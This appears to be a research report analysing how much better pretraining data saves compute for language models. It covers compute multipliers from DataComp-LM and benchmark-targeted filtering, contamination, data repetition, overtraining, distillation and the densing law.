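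The results depend heavily on the choice of good examples. Half of the 200,000 examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and half from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. When Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles instead, a 7-billion-parameter model's CORE score fell from 41.0 to 35.7. They also asked 16 AI students and professors to rate about 500 pages. The filter that agreed most closely with the raters produced a worse model than several filters that agreed less.

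So the researchers had to find the right examples by trial and error. All the project's runs took about 1.2 million H100 hours, over 160 times as much as one run at the largest standard scale. OpenHermes also consists partly of text from OpenAI's models, so stronger models helped to define what the filter selects. A compute multiplier leaves out both the compute used in the search and the help from stronger models, although anyone can now use the finished dataset without repeating the search.

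### Working out a multiplier

Li and colleagues published enough scores to calculate compute multipliers directly. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 56 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline using 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, scored 37.1 on CORE. A model trained on C4 needed 6.9 billion parameters, 138 billion tokens and 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to get the same score. The ratio of the two compute figures gives a multiplier of about 6.1.

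The other datasets have no run that scored exactly 37.1, so their compute has to be interpolated. RefinedWeb, a later web dataset, scored 33.2 at the smaller scale and 39.7 at the larger one. A score of 37.1 is 60% of the way between them. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, RefinedWeb needs 6.1^0.6, or about 2.9 times, as much compute as DCLM-Baseline. The same calculation gives the other figures in the last column:

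| Dataset | CORE at 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | CORE at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | Compute needed to score 37.1, relative to DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 37.1 | 6.1 |
| RedPajama | 31.6 | 37.8 | 4.9 |
| Dolma | 31.5 | 38.2 | 4.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 33.2 | 39.7 | 2.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 37.1 | 44.8 | 1 |

The new dataset's advantage is therefore about threefold to sixfold, depending on which older dataset it replaces. These figures are also sensitive to noise. If the DCLM-Baseline model had scored one point lower, its multiplier over C4 would have been 4.6 instead of 6.1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore the variation between runs.

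### Tenfold or threefold

Gundlach and colleagues took their rough threefold limit on data's contribution from this study, but they also write that the study claims a tenfold efficiency gain for DCLM-Baseline.

Li and colleagues' main figures are somewhat lower than tenfold. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, used 6.6 times less compute than Meta's Llama 3 8B and performed about as well. An earlier model used 7 times less compute than Llama 2 7B and scored 5 points higher on MMLU but slightly lower on CORE.

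Neither comparison is controlled, because Meta used its own recipes as well as its own data. The Llama models also had to serve other purposes. Li and colleagues admit that their models are weaker at code and mathematics, which they attribute to their focus on language understanding.

Overtraining also inflates the Llama 3 figure. Meta trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, and at that point each extra token improves the model very little. With the scaling-law constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's larger size and extra tokens should lower its loss by only about 0.04. Developers who chose the best model size for their compute budget could get the same improvement with about 2.6 times the compute. By this estimate, the 6.6-fold saving corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.6, some of which may come from the training recipe.

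The factor of 3 measures how much the older datasets differ from one another. In the table above, C4 needs only about twice as much compute as RefinedWeb. Gundlach and colleagues' limit is therefore reasonable for their study, which covered progress up to 2023, before DCLM-Baseline came out in 2024. It would be too low for a study that covered one more year and started from C4.

Even C4 is a filtered dataset, so none of these multipliers measures the gain over raw web text. That gain would probably be larger at these scales.

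### Fitting curves first

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers trained 53 models on each of 11 datasets, a more careful method than comparing a few runs. The models had up to 6.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 152 billion tokens. For each dataset and benchmark, the researchers fitted a scaling law to the models' loss on the correct answers, then an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy. Together, the two fits predict how accurate a model trained on that dataset will be at any compute budget.

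To get a multiplier, they divided the range of accuracies into bins, calculated how much compute each dataset needs in each bin, and averaged the ratios. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to one lucky run, but it hides any change in the multiplier with scale.

Their own selection method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), explicitly selects pages that resemble benchmark questions. It turns the questions and a sample of 10 million web pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then ranks the pages by their similarity to each question and scores each page by its best rank. A simple classifier learns to predict these scores so that it can filter the whole pool. BETR uses the benchmarks' training questions, not their test questions.

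They applied BETR and its rivals to two pools. One was DCLM's web text after the heuristic rules. The other was Nemotron-CC, a 6.3-trillion-token dataset from Nvidia, of which 1.9 trillion tokens are text that a model had rephrased. Nvidia's developers sorted the pages by quality, then had the model rephrase the worst ones once and the best ones in five different styles. Each multiplier below compares the selected text with its whole pool, averaged over ten benchmarks:

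| Selection method | DCLM's pool | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC's own high-quality subset | – | 1.7 |
| DCLM's classifier | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| BETR, aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| BETR, aimed at the ten test benchmarks | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The figure of 2.6 for DCLM's classifier is close to the 2.9 interpolated from Li and colleagues' scores, even though the Apple team trained new models and used a different set of benchmarks. The two studies are not fully independent, because Apple researchers also worked on *DataComp-LM* and several benchmarks appear in both.

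The 1.7 multiplier for Nemotron-CC measures the benefit of picking its best pages and provides little evidence about whether rephrasing helped. The whole Nemotron-CC pool beat DCLM's pool, but its developers also cleaned and deduplicated it differently. To isolate the effect of rephrasing, researchers would need to train models on the same pages with and without it, and count the compute used to write the new versions.

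### Why the multipliers don't multiply

DCLM's classifier and BETR do the same job, so their gains of 2.6 and 4.7 are not successive steps that multiply to a 12-fold gain. A developer who replaces DCLM's classifier with BETR ends up with a total gain of 4.7, and the switch itself contributes only a factor of 1.8 (4.7/2.6).

Improvements at different stages can also overlap. DCLM's classifier gives a compute multiplier of 2.6 on DCLM's pool but only 1.9 on Nemotron-CC, which was already better and so had less room to improve.

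A change that improves one dataset can make a better one worse. Li and colleagues replaced a third of several web datasets with sources usually considered high-quality, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This raised the CORE score of a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points, equivalent to about 1.6 times the compute, but lowered the score of a model trained on DCLM-Baseline by 1.2 points. Multiplying the gain on C4 by the published gain for DCLM-Baseline would therefore count an improvement that doesn't occur on DCLM-Baseline.

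The choice of baseline matters just as much, because a weaker baseline gives a larger multiplier. The same BETR dataset has a multiplier of 4.7 over the whole of Nemotron-CC, 2.8 over its high-quality subset and 2.5 over data selected by DCLM's classifier. All three figures are correct, but only the last compares the dataset with the best alternative that other developers already had.

Papers also emphasise their best result. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* gives a 2.1-fold gain over DCLM's classifier as its main figure, roughly midway between the 1.8 and 2.5 it found for the two pools. Those figures are for the version of BETR aimed at the test benchmarks. The version aimed at other benchmarks gained only about 1.2-fold on DCLM's pool and 1.6-fold on Nemotron-CC, which is probably a better guide to BETR's value for general use. DCLM-Baseline has a milder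 form of the same problem. Its makers chose it after comparing hundreds of runs on the benchmarks they then reported, so some of its lead may be luck.

Converting these multipliers to annual rates requires another arbitrary choice, the baseline dataset. DCLM-Baseline (2024) implies a gain of about 1.4-fold a year over C4 (2019), but almost threefold a year over RefinedWeb (2023). The slower rate is more informative because it covers a longer period, and it is close to the 1.5-fold a year that Patel and Han found. But progress within that period was uneven. RedPajama and Dolma came out about four years after C4 and reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by only 20–26%.

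## Why the multipliers change with benchmark and scale

Patel and Han's 12-fold gain and DCLM-Baseline's threefold to sixfold gain come from training runs below 10²² FLOP, scored mostly on question-answering tests. The same text could have a very different multiplier on another test or in a much larger run.

### What filters improve

Filters tend to favour some subjects over others. FineWeb-Edu's multiplier over C4, for example, is well above 1 on MMLU but a little below 1 on HellaSwag and PIQA.

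A filter can also raise benchmark scores without making a model better at predicting good text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied the most common kind of learned filter, a classifier that distinguishes a small reference set of good documents from ordinary web pages. They tried five reference sets and trained 350-million-parameter models on the pages that scored highest. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with four of the five reference sets, the model's loss on the reference documents fell at first and then rose. With two of those four, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting the reference documents than no filtering. The fifth reference set, which didn't show this pattern, was ARC-Easy itself, and it also gave the best ARC-Easy scores.

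The classifier ranks pages by the ratio of how common such a page is in the reference set to how common it is on the web. Suppose one style makes up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, and another makes up 1% and 0.1%. The ratios are 2 and 10, so a strict filter selects the second style first, although it is rare even in the reference set. In one reference set, the documents with the highest scores were the most similar to ARC-Easy questions. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering only aligns training text better with the benchmarks. That may be too dismissive, since answering science questions is a useful ability. But this alignment is another reason why studies based on loss can miss gains from data.

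Developers also choose reference documents that look like tests, as they did for DCLM-Baseline. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on small models for personal devices, lists instruction data and textbook-style text written by language models among its classifier's good examples.

### Contamination and fresh tests

Apple's benchmark-targeted ranking kept only part of its advantage over DCLM's classifier when the researchers targeted benchmarks other than the ten used for testing. On a log scale, about a third of the gain remained on one pool of text and half on the other.

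Training text can also contain the test questions. Developers try to remove copies, but their programs mostly look for matching strings of text and miss reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for reworded questions in all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in that data, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. None of the standard removal methods the paper tested caught more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

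They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on that half and by just as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Scores on a related detective-story benchmark did not change, but this is only weak evidence that the gain was narrow, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those stories. With MBPP, the gain carried over to another programming benchmark, HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

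A more realistic experiment included reworded questions at the rate estimated for natural training data, four per test question in every 10,000 examples. Three models trained on this mix scored 10–11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, more than half of the difference came from the model trained on clean data getting worse late in training.

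To remove the effect of contamination, researchers therefore need a different benchmark that tests the same skill, not just new questions for the old one. This matters for comparisons across time because OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset in Patel and Han's experiment, is older than MMLU. Only the later datasets could contain reworded MMLU questions, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the 12-fold gain comes from those questions.

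### How well small runs rank datasets

Even with a good test, small experiments are noisy. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small experiments pick the better of two datasets. The study trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, with 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of datasets, it checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters. Rankings at 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 150-million-parameter models used about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, close to Patel and Han's largest budget, and the 1-billion-parameter models used roughly 50 times as much.

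For some datasets, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models on individual tasks had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across random seeds. Averaging several tasks reduces this noise, but a difference of a point or two can change a multiplier considerably, as with DCLM-Baseline.

The number of runs a developer needs also depends on the task. Tiny models were enough to rank datasets for ARC-Easy, while HellaSwag needed much more compute and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was hardly predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that loss on generic text is a poor guide to benchmark scores. Magnusson and colleagues got better results by measuring the probability a model gives to the right answer, which can rise before the model starts choosing that answer. This made even two programming benchmarks about 80% predictable, but it did not help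 with two mathematics benchmarks.

Training settings can also change the ranking of datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with a more strictly deduplicated version of it, using models with 125 million parameters. Slightly increasing the learning rate changed which dataset was better. Li and colleagues had found a stable ranking across several settings, probably because their datasets differed more from one another.

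Wang and colleagues recommend using a very low learning rate for small test runs. With this change, 23 datasets ranked in nearly the same order on small models as on 1-billion-parameter models with tuned settings (rank correlation above 0.95). However, a model trained this slowly learns very little, so the method shows which dataset is better but doesn't give a realistic compute multiplier.

### When the exponents differ

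A ranking of datasets that is correct at one scale can be wrong at another if their performance curves cross. Magnusson and colleagues saw frequent crossings, although they could not always distinguish them from noise. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating each dataset's curve, and none did better than ranking the datasets by their results at one small model size.

Suppose that old and new data have the same loss floor, E, but that loss falls towards it at different rates as compute, C, grows:

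L_old = E + a × C^(−p)

L_new = E + b × C^(−q)

Let C′ be the compute at which the old data gives the same loss as the new data does at C. Then a × C′^(−p) = b × C^(−q). Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the multiplier:

M(C) = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is constant. Otherwise, a multiplier of M₀ measured at C₀ becomes:

M(C) = M₀ × (C/C₀)^(q/p − 1)

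The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues imply that p is about 0.18. The table starts with a fivefold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP and shows what happens to it for different values of q:

| Exponent with the new data, q | Multiplier at 10²² FLOP | Multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.17 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.18 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.19 | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| 0.20 | 10.8 | 23 |

A difference of 0.01 in the exponent is enough to halve or double the gain over six orders of magnitude, and exponents are rarely known that precisely. The original and corrected fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments imply p = 0.154 and p = 0.178, respectively, although both fits describe essentially the same models.

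*DataComp-LM* suggests that a good dataset's advantage can grow with scale, at least for a while. DCLM-Baseline led C4 by 6.6 points on CORE at 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and by 7.7 points at 5.7 × 10²¹. If C4's scores kept rising at the same rate, the multiplier would have grown from about 6 to about 8. This estimate extrapolates from only two runs per dataset, and neither DCLM-Baseline run used up the supply of filtered text.

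### Running out of filtered text

Once a developer has used all the filtered data, further training has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed how this can reverse a filter's advantage. They trained models to match images with captions, starting from a pool of 128 million pairs. One popular filter kept the best 10%. After processing 128 million pairs, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tasks than models trained on the full pool. Beyond about 450 million, the models trained on the full pool scored higher. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for each pair in the full pool.

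They modelled error as a × n^b + d, where n is the number of examples seen, d is the lowest possible error, and b is a negative exponent that describes how useful the data is. Each repetition makes b weaker. After k earlier viewings it becomes:

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

τ is the half-life, measured in repetitions. If it were 5, the exponent would be half as strong on the sixth viewing and a quarter as strong on the eleventh. A good example therefore starts out more useful than a mediocre one but can become less useful than a mediocre example the model has not seen. The best threshold depends on compute: with a second filter, keeping the top 10–20% worked best for short runs, and keeping the top 40% worked best for the longest.

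These models learn by comparing pairs with one another, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of comparisons. Goyal and colleagues therefore expect the reversal might come later with a larger pool. Language models also rarely see the same text dozens of times, but the shortage could still affect them. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would go through DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens about one and a half times, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about 11 times. Overtraining would add many more passes.

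### Training on unfiltered text

Mohri and colleagues tested how language models perform when compute is plentiful but text is scarce. They took random samples of Common Crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often for many passes. They wanted to know how low they could get the loss with each dataset, however much compute it took. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic text.

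On the smallest pool, they compared unfiltered text with the results of five filters:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Pages without too much repetition | 45.3% |
| English pages | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb's full set of rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

With little compute, the unfiltered text was the worst choice. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on it than on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models needed fewer training tokens to reach that point, while the 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do better on unfiltered text than on the four larger filtered sets.

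The first DCLM-Baseline comparison was rather unfair, since 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only about 14 million. When Mohri and colleagues used 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens instead, unfiltered text still did better. Benchmark scores were noisier than loss but showed roughly the same pattern.

The researchers also added two kinds of junk to the pool: random strings of invented words, and extra web pages with their words in random order. The junk made small models worse, but the gap closed as models grew. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when there were several times as many junk tokens as normal ones. Shuffled pages still carry some information because related words such as "France" and "Paris" appear together. The model lost its advantage at predicting the first word of a document, where there was no earlier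 text to indicate whether the document was shuffled.

False text that looks reliable would probably do more harm. For four MMLU subjects, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to the questions and used a language model to classify them. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

### How far away the crossing point is

The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the pool. To do better on unfiltered text than on RefinedWeb's selection, a 1-billion-parameter model needed roughly one pass over a 670-million-token pool, three over a 2-billion-token pool, and ten over a 10-billion-token pool. A pool 15 times as large thus took about 150 times as much compute. On the largest pool, an 80-million-parameter model never did better with unfiltered text.

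Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the whole 240-trillion-token collection under two alternative assumptions: that developers train on 600 tokens per parameter, or that they make four passes over the pool. Both extrapolations put the crossing point near 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is based on a 2025 source. It is also ten times the 10²⁹ FLOP projected by 2030 in a forecast they cite.

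The agreement between the two methods is only somewhat reassuring, because they describe very different models. At 10³⁰ FLOP, the method that uses 600 tokens per parameter implies about 17 trillion parameters and about 42 passes over the pool, while the method that uses four passes implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both methods also extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large, which would contain a higher share of duplicates.

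The extrapolation covers only RefinedWeb, so the crossing point for DCLM-Baseline could be elsewhere. It also assumes dense models and ordinary pretraining without synthetic text. If synthetic text effectively enlarges the supply of good data, the crossing point would move further away. Developers can also loosen a strict filter gradually as their budgets grow instead of dropping it, which would preserve some of its benefit.

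Some gains from curation would also remain at the crossing point, because the "unfiltered" pool already benefits from Li and colleagues' better text extraction. The experiment shows that discarding pages can become counterproductive, but not that cleaning them can.

### Scaling laws with a quality term

A scaling law that includes data quality could, in principle, predict these changes without a full-size run. The law of Subramanyam and colleagues is too simple to do this because it amounts to multiplying the number of tokens by a fixed quality factor, so its curves for good and bad data never cross.

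Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, add repetition. They sorted web text into six quality levels and calculated the information a model gains from each level as:

f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

Here f is the information per token at that quality level, M is the number of different tokens, R is the average number of times the model trains on each one, K is the total number of training tokens, and λ depends on model size. As R grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so further repetition adds almost nothing. The loss depends on the total information from all six levels, raised to the power −0.044.

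The law was fitted to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. It predicted the loss for new mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. Ordinary scaling laws underestimated the loss for mixtures with a lot of repetition. The mixture chosen with the new law for a 2.5-billion-parameter model beat four alternatives. About half of its tokens came from the top 5% of pages, and nearly all the rest came from the next 15%.

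This is useful for choosing how strictly to filter a known collection, but less useful for estimating multipliers at the frontier. Because the exponent is so small, a 0.96% error in loss corresponds to an error of about 24% in information. The largest test run used about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, almost 30,000 times less than 5 × 10²⁶. The values of f also come from one web collection, so a developer who adds books or synthetic text would need new experiments to estimate their value.

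Small training runs may also understate the harm from repeated data. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on limited pools of documents. The smallest models did about as well as they would have with unlimited text, but the loss in performance grew quickly with model size. More capable models also responded more similarly to a document and its translation, so text that is new to a small model may be partly a repeat for a large one. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to measure the harm from translations and paraphrases directly, and used exact copies as a worst case.

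## Small capable models: longer training or better data

In 2022, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU with 70 billion parameters. *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 65.9% with 2.3 billion. Better data is one possible explanation for how a model about 31 times smaller can do almost as well.

But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. Alibaba trained an earlier generation, Qwen3, on 36 trillion tokens. If it used as many for Qwen3.5-2B, training took about 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 5.9 × 10²³ for the much larger Chinchilla.

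Developers can make a small model more capable by overtraining it, training it on better text, or distilling it from a larger model. The effect of overtraining is the easiest to estimate because the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues covers it.

### What overtraining costs

Llama 3 8B is the standard example of a small model trained for longer than is compute-optimal. Meta (2024) estimated the compute-optimal amount of text for a model this size at about 200 billion tokens, but trained it on 15 trillion. Performance was still improving at 15 trillion, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

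Under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the model's loss is 0.205 above the floor. Its limited size accounts for 0.173 of this and its limited number of tokens for only 0.032, so it had much more to gain from extra parameters than from extra text. A compute-optimal model balances the two, so that moving a little compute from one to the other gains nothing. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the balance occurs when:

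α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term then makes up β/(α + β), or 51%, of the loss above the floor. If that loss totals 0.205, the size term is 0.105, which corresponds to 34 billion parameters, and the data term is 0.100, which corresponds to 640 billion tokens. Training that model would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 18% of the 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP that Llama 3 8B took.

The result depends heavily on the constants:

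| Constants | Compute-optimal model with the same loss | Its compute relative to Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 26 billion parameters, 2.3 trillion tokens | 50% |
| Original, before rounding | 30 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens | 40% |
| Corrected | 34 billion parameters, 0.64 trillion tokens | 18% |

The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably changes the answer. The corrected constants are a better guide. They imply about 19 tokens per parameter here, close to the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, while the printed constants imply nearly 90.

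With any of these constants, overtraining gave Meta a model three to four times smaller but used at least twice as much compute. Meta acknowledges that larger models can match its small ones with less training compute, but people generally prefer small models because they are much cheaper to run. At 2 operations per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model uses about 5 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per generated token than the 34-billion-parameter one. These savings equal the extra training compute after about 11 trillion generated tokens.

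Overtraining therefore can't explain why the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall among major developers, and a nearly 8,000-fold fall when they included small developers. To the extent that the small developers' models were overtrained, other improvements must have saved more compute than overtraining added.

There is also a limit to how much overtraining can shrink a model. With unlimited text, the token term disappears and only the size term remains. A compute-optimal model reaches the same loss when it is larger by a factor of:

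((α + β)/β)^(1/α)

This is about 6.8 with the corrected constants and about 10 with the printed ones. Chinchilla is 31 times as large as Qwen3.5-2B and roughly compute-optimal, so overtraining alone should not be enough to close the gap. This isn't conclusive because MMLU scores may not follow loss, and the two teams may have run the test differently.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) finds that the usual way of fitting the formula overestimates the benefit of extra tokens in extremely long runs. Its experiments still confirm that very small models can match larger ones if trained on enough text, and that quality keeps improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. If the overestimate applies to Llama 3 8B, the matching compute-optimal model has fewer than 34 billion parameters, and overtraining took even more extra compute to reach the same loss than the formula implies.

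### More tokens in each generation

The Llama series seems to be evidence that small models improved because they were trained on more tokens. Meta's smallest models stayed at 7 or 8 billion parameters while their training text grew from 1 trillion tokens for Llama 1 (according to *Agentic Large Language Models*) to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Meta describes the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as "a major leap".

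The scaling law predicts a fairly modest improvement from the extra tokens alone. Under this law, Llama 2 7B matches a compute-optimal model with about 20 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B matches one with 34 billion. Llama 3 8B used 8.6 times as much training compute as Llama 2 7B. Training it on 36 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba used for Qwen3, would raise its compute-optimal equivalent only to 38 billion parameters.

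Longer training may improve benchmark scores more than it improves loss on general text, as Meta's own observations suggest. But Meta also changed the training data between Llama 2 and Llama 3. It used Llama 2 to produce training examples for its quality classifiers, removed pages with similar meanings, and included four times as much code. The new tokeniser also encoded the same text in up to 15% fewer tokens. The improvement between the two models is therefore poor evidence that token count mattered more than data quality.

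### Fewer and better tokens

Microsoft's Phi series is the best-known case for better data. According to *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), this line of work began in 2023 with competitive models trained on 7 billion tokens of textbook-style text, and the Phi family extended it to larger models. Llama 3 8B used over 2,000 times as many tokens as those first models, so the quantity of data cannot explain their results.

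The textbooks' contribution is less clear. If a stronger model writes them, a small model trained on them is partly learning from the stronger model. Text written to teach a subject can also resemble the tests for that subject. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) warns that some developers who use synthetic data have over-optimised their models for benchmarks, though it does not say this of Phi specifically. The high developer multiplier that Mertens and colleagues estimated for Microsoft can't show what the textbooks contributed, because it also comes from benchmark scores. Scores on a different benchmark of the same skills would be better evidence.

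In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case using public data. They trained a model with 949 million parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens, drawn repeatedly from about 2 trillion tokens of curated text. To choose the mix, they estimated how much individual examples reduced the model's loss on small collections of code, mathematics and general knowledge, and gave more weight to the datasets whose examples helped most. The model matched or beat Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning benchmarks after training on 11.7% as many tokens. Before fine-tuning, it scored 46.3% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, compared with 30.5% for Qwen3-0.6B.

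MobileLLM-R1 was pretrained on about a ninth as many tokens as Qwen3-0.6B, but because it has over 50% more parameters, pretraining it took about a fifth as much compute.

More importantly, better data may not be needed to explain the result. The corrected scaling law predicts a loss of 2.23 for MobileLLM-R1 and 2.27 for Qwen3-0.6B even if every token is equally useful. Both sets of original constants also predict a lower loss for MobileLLM-R1. Alibaba had trained its model so far beyond the compute-optimal point that a somewhat larger model could do better with a fraction of the compute. The formula doesn't predict HumanEval scores, and the 16-point lead there may well come from a better choice of text. But the comparison is much weaker evidence for data quality than the 11.7% figure suggests.

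Fine-tuning data also contributed. Zhao and colleagues report five times the accuracy of an OLMo model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and twice that of SmolLM2 1.7B. They then fine-tuned the competing models on the same reasoning examples as their own:

| Model | Parameters | MATH | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1 | 0.95 billion | 57.8% | 68.5% |
| OLMo-2 | 1.48 billion | 53.0% | 58.8% |
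| SmolLM2 | 1.71 billion | 41.4% | 50.5% |

MobileLLM-R1 still came first despite being the smallest model, which is decent evidence that its base model was better. But its MATH score, originally five times OLMo's, was now less than 5 percentage points higher. Most of the original lead apparently came from the reasoning examples rather than the pretraining text.

### Learning from larger models

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests instead that distillation is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling, because small models learn from the largest ones and improve as those do.

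Distillation played some part even in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used its 405-billion-parameter flagship to improve the smaller models during post-training. The compute figure for the 8-billion-parameter model leaves out the flagship's training, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 50 times as much.

MobileLLM-R2, a 2026 successor to MobileLLM-R1, gives a clearer idea of how much distillation can add. It has 2.5 billion parameters, and its developers document its training data mix in detail. Pretraining used only 1.2 trillion tokens and about one-fourteenth of the compute that OLMo-3 7B used on 5.9 trillion tokens. Yet the model outperforms OLMo-3 7B on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

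MobileLLM-R2 averaged 43.9% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems before a final round of distillation and 54.9% after it. The larger OLMo-3 7B averaged about 48.6%, so MobileLLM-R2 would have been behind without that step. On SWE-Bench, a version of MobileLLM-R2 fine-tuned only on long reasoning problems scored 0%, while one also fine-tuned on examples of multi-step work with software tools scored 27%.

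On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, MobileLLM-R2 scored 56.5%, behind OLMo-3 7B at 63.4% and Qwen3.5-2B at 65.9%. Pretraining on a small amount of text was enough for excellent results on the tasks its developers targeted, but did not give it the broad knowledge of models trained on much more.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure the progress of small models with a single number, capability density, which is a model's effective number of parameters divided by its actual number. The effective number is the size that a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to get the same benchmark scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

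Sun Maosong's team trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve that predicts loss on the benchmark answers from model size and token count. A second curve, fitted using larger models as well, converts this loss into a score. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend the team named the densing law. A later version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025, and Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports a doubling time of 3.5 months for this version. At that rate, density grows about 170-fold over the period.

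This claim is about parameters, not training compute. The reference models are always trained on 1 trillion tokens, so training a model on more tokens raises its density even if the kind of text and the recipe stay the same. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens should match a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model would have a density of 2.9 but would take about five times as much compute to train as the larger one.

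Xiao and colleagues report densities of about 3 for Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts Gemma 2 9B's training text at 8 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, training on that much text would give a density of 2.5 without any other improvement.

Overtraining cannot account for the whole trend. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, although Meta trained it on about as many tokens as the reference models get. Going from 0.1 to 3 is a thirtyfold gain. If extra tokens supplied a factor of 2.5, they account for about 27% of the gain on a log scale, and other causes account for the remaining factor of 12. This division is rough because Xiao and colleagues measured loss on benchmark answers, while the Chinchilla constants describe loss on general text.

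Better text probably explains much of the remaining factor, but better recipes and distillation also contribute. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better pretraining data, while Tsinghua University also credits architecture and training algorithms. Gemma 2 9B is a distilled model, so its density reflects overtraining, data and a larger teacher.

Most of the other compressed models that Xiao and colleagues examined were less dense than the larger models they came from. Distillation may still have helped, but testing that would require comparing each distilled model with one of the same size trained without a teacher.

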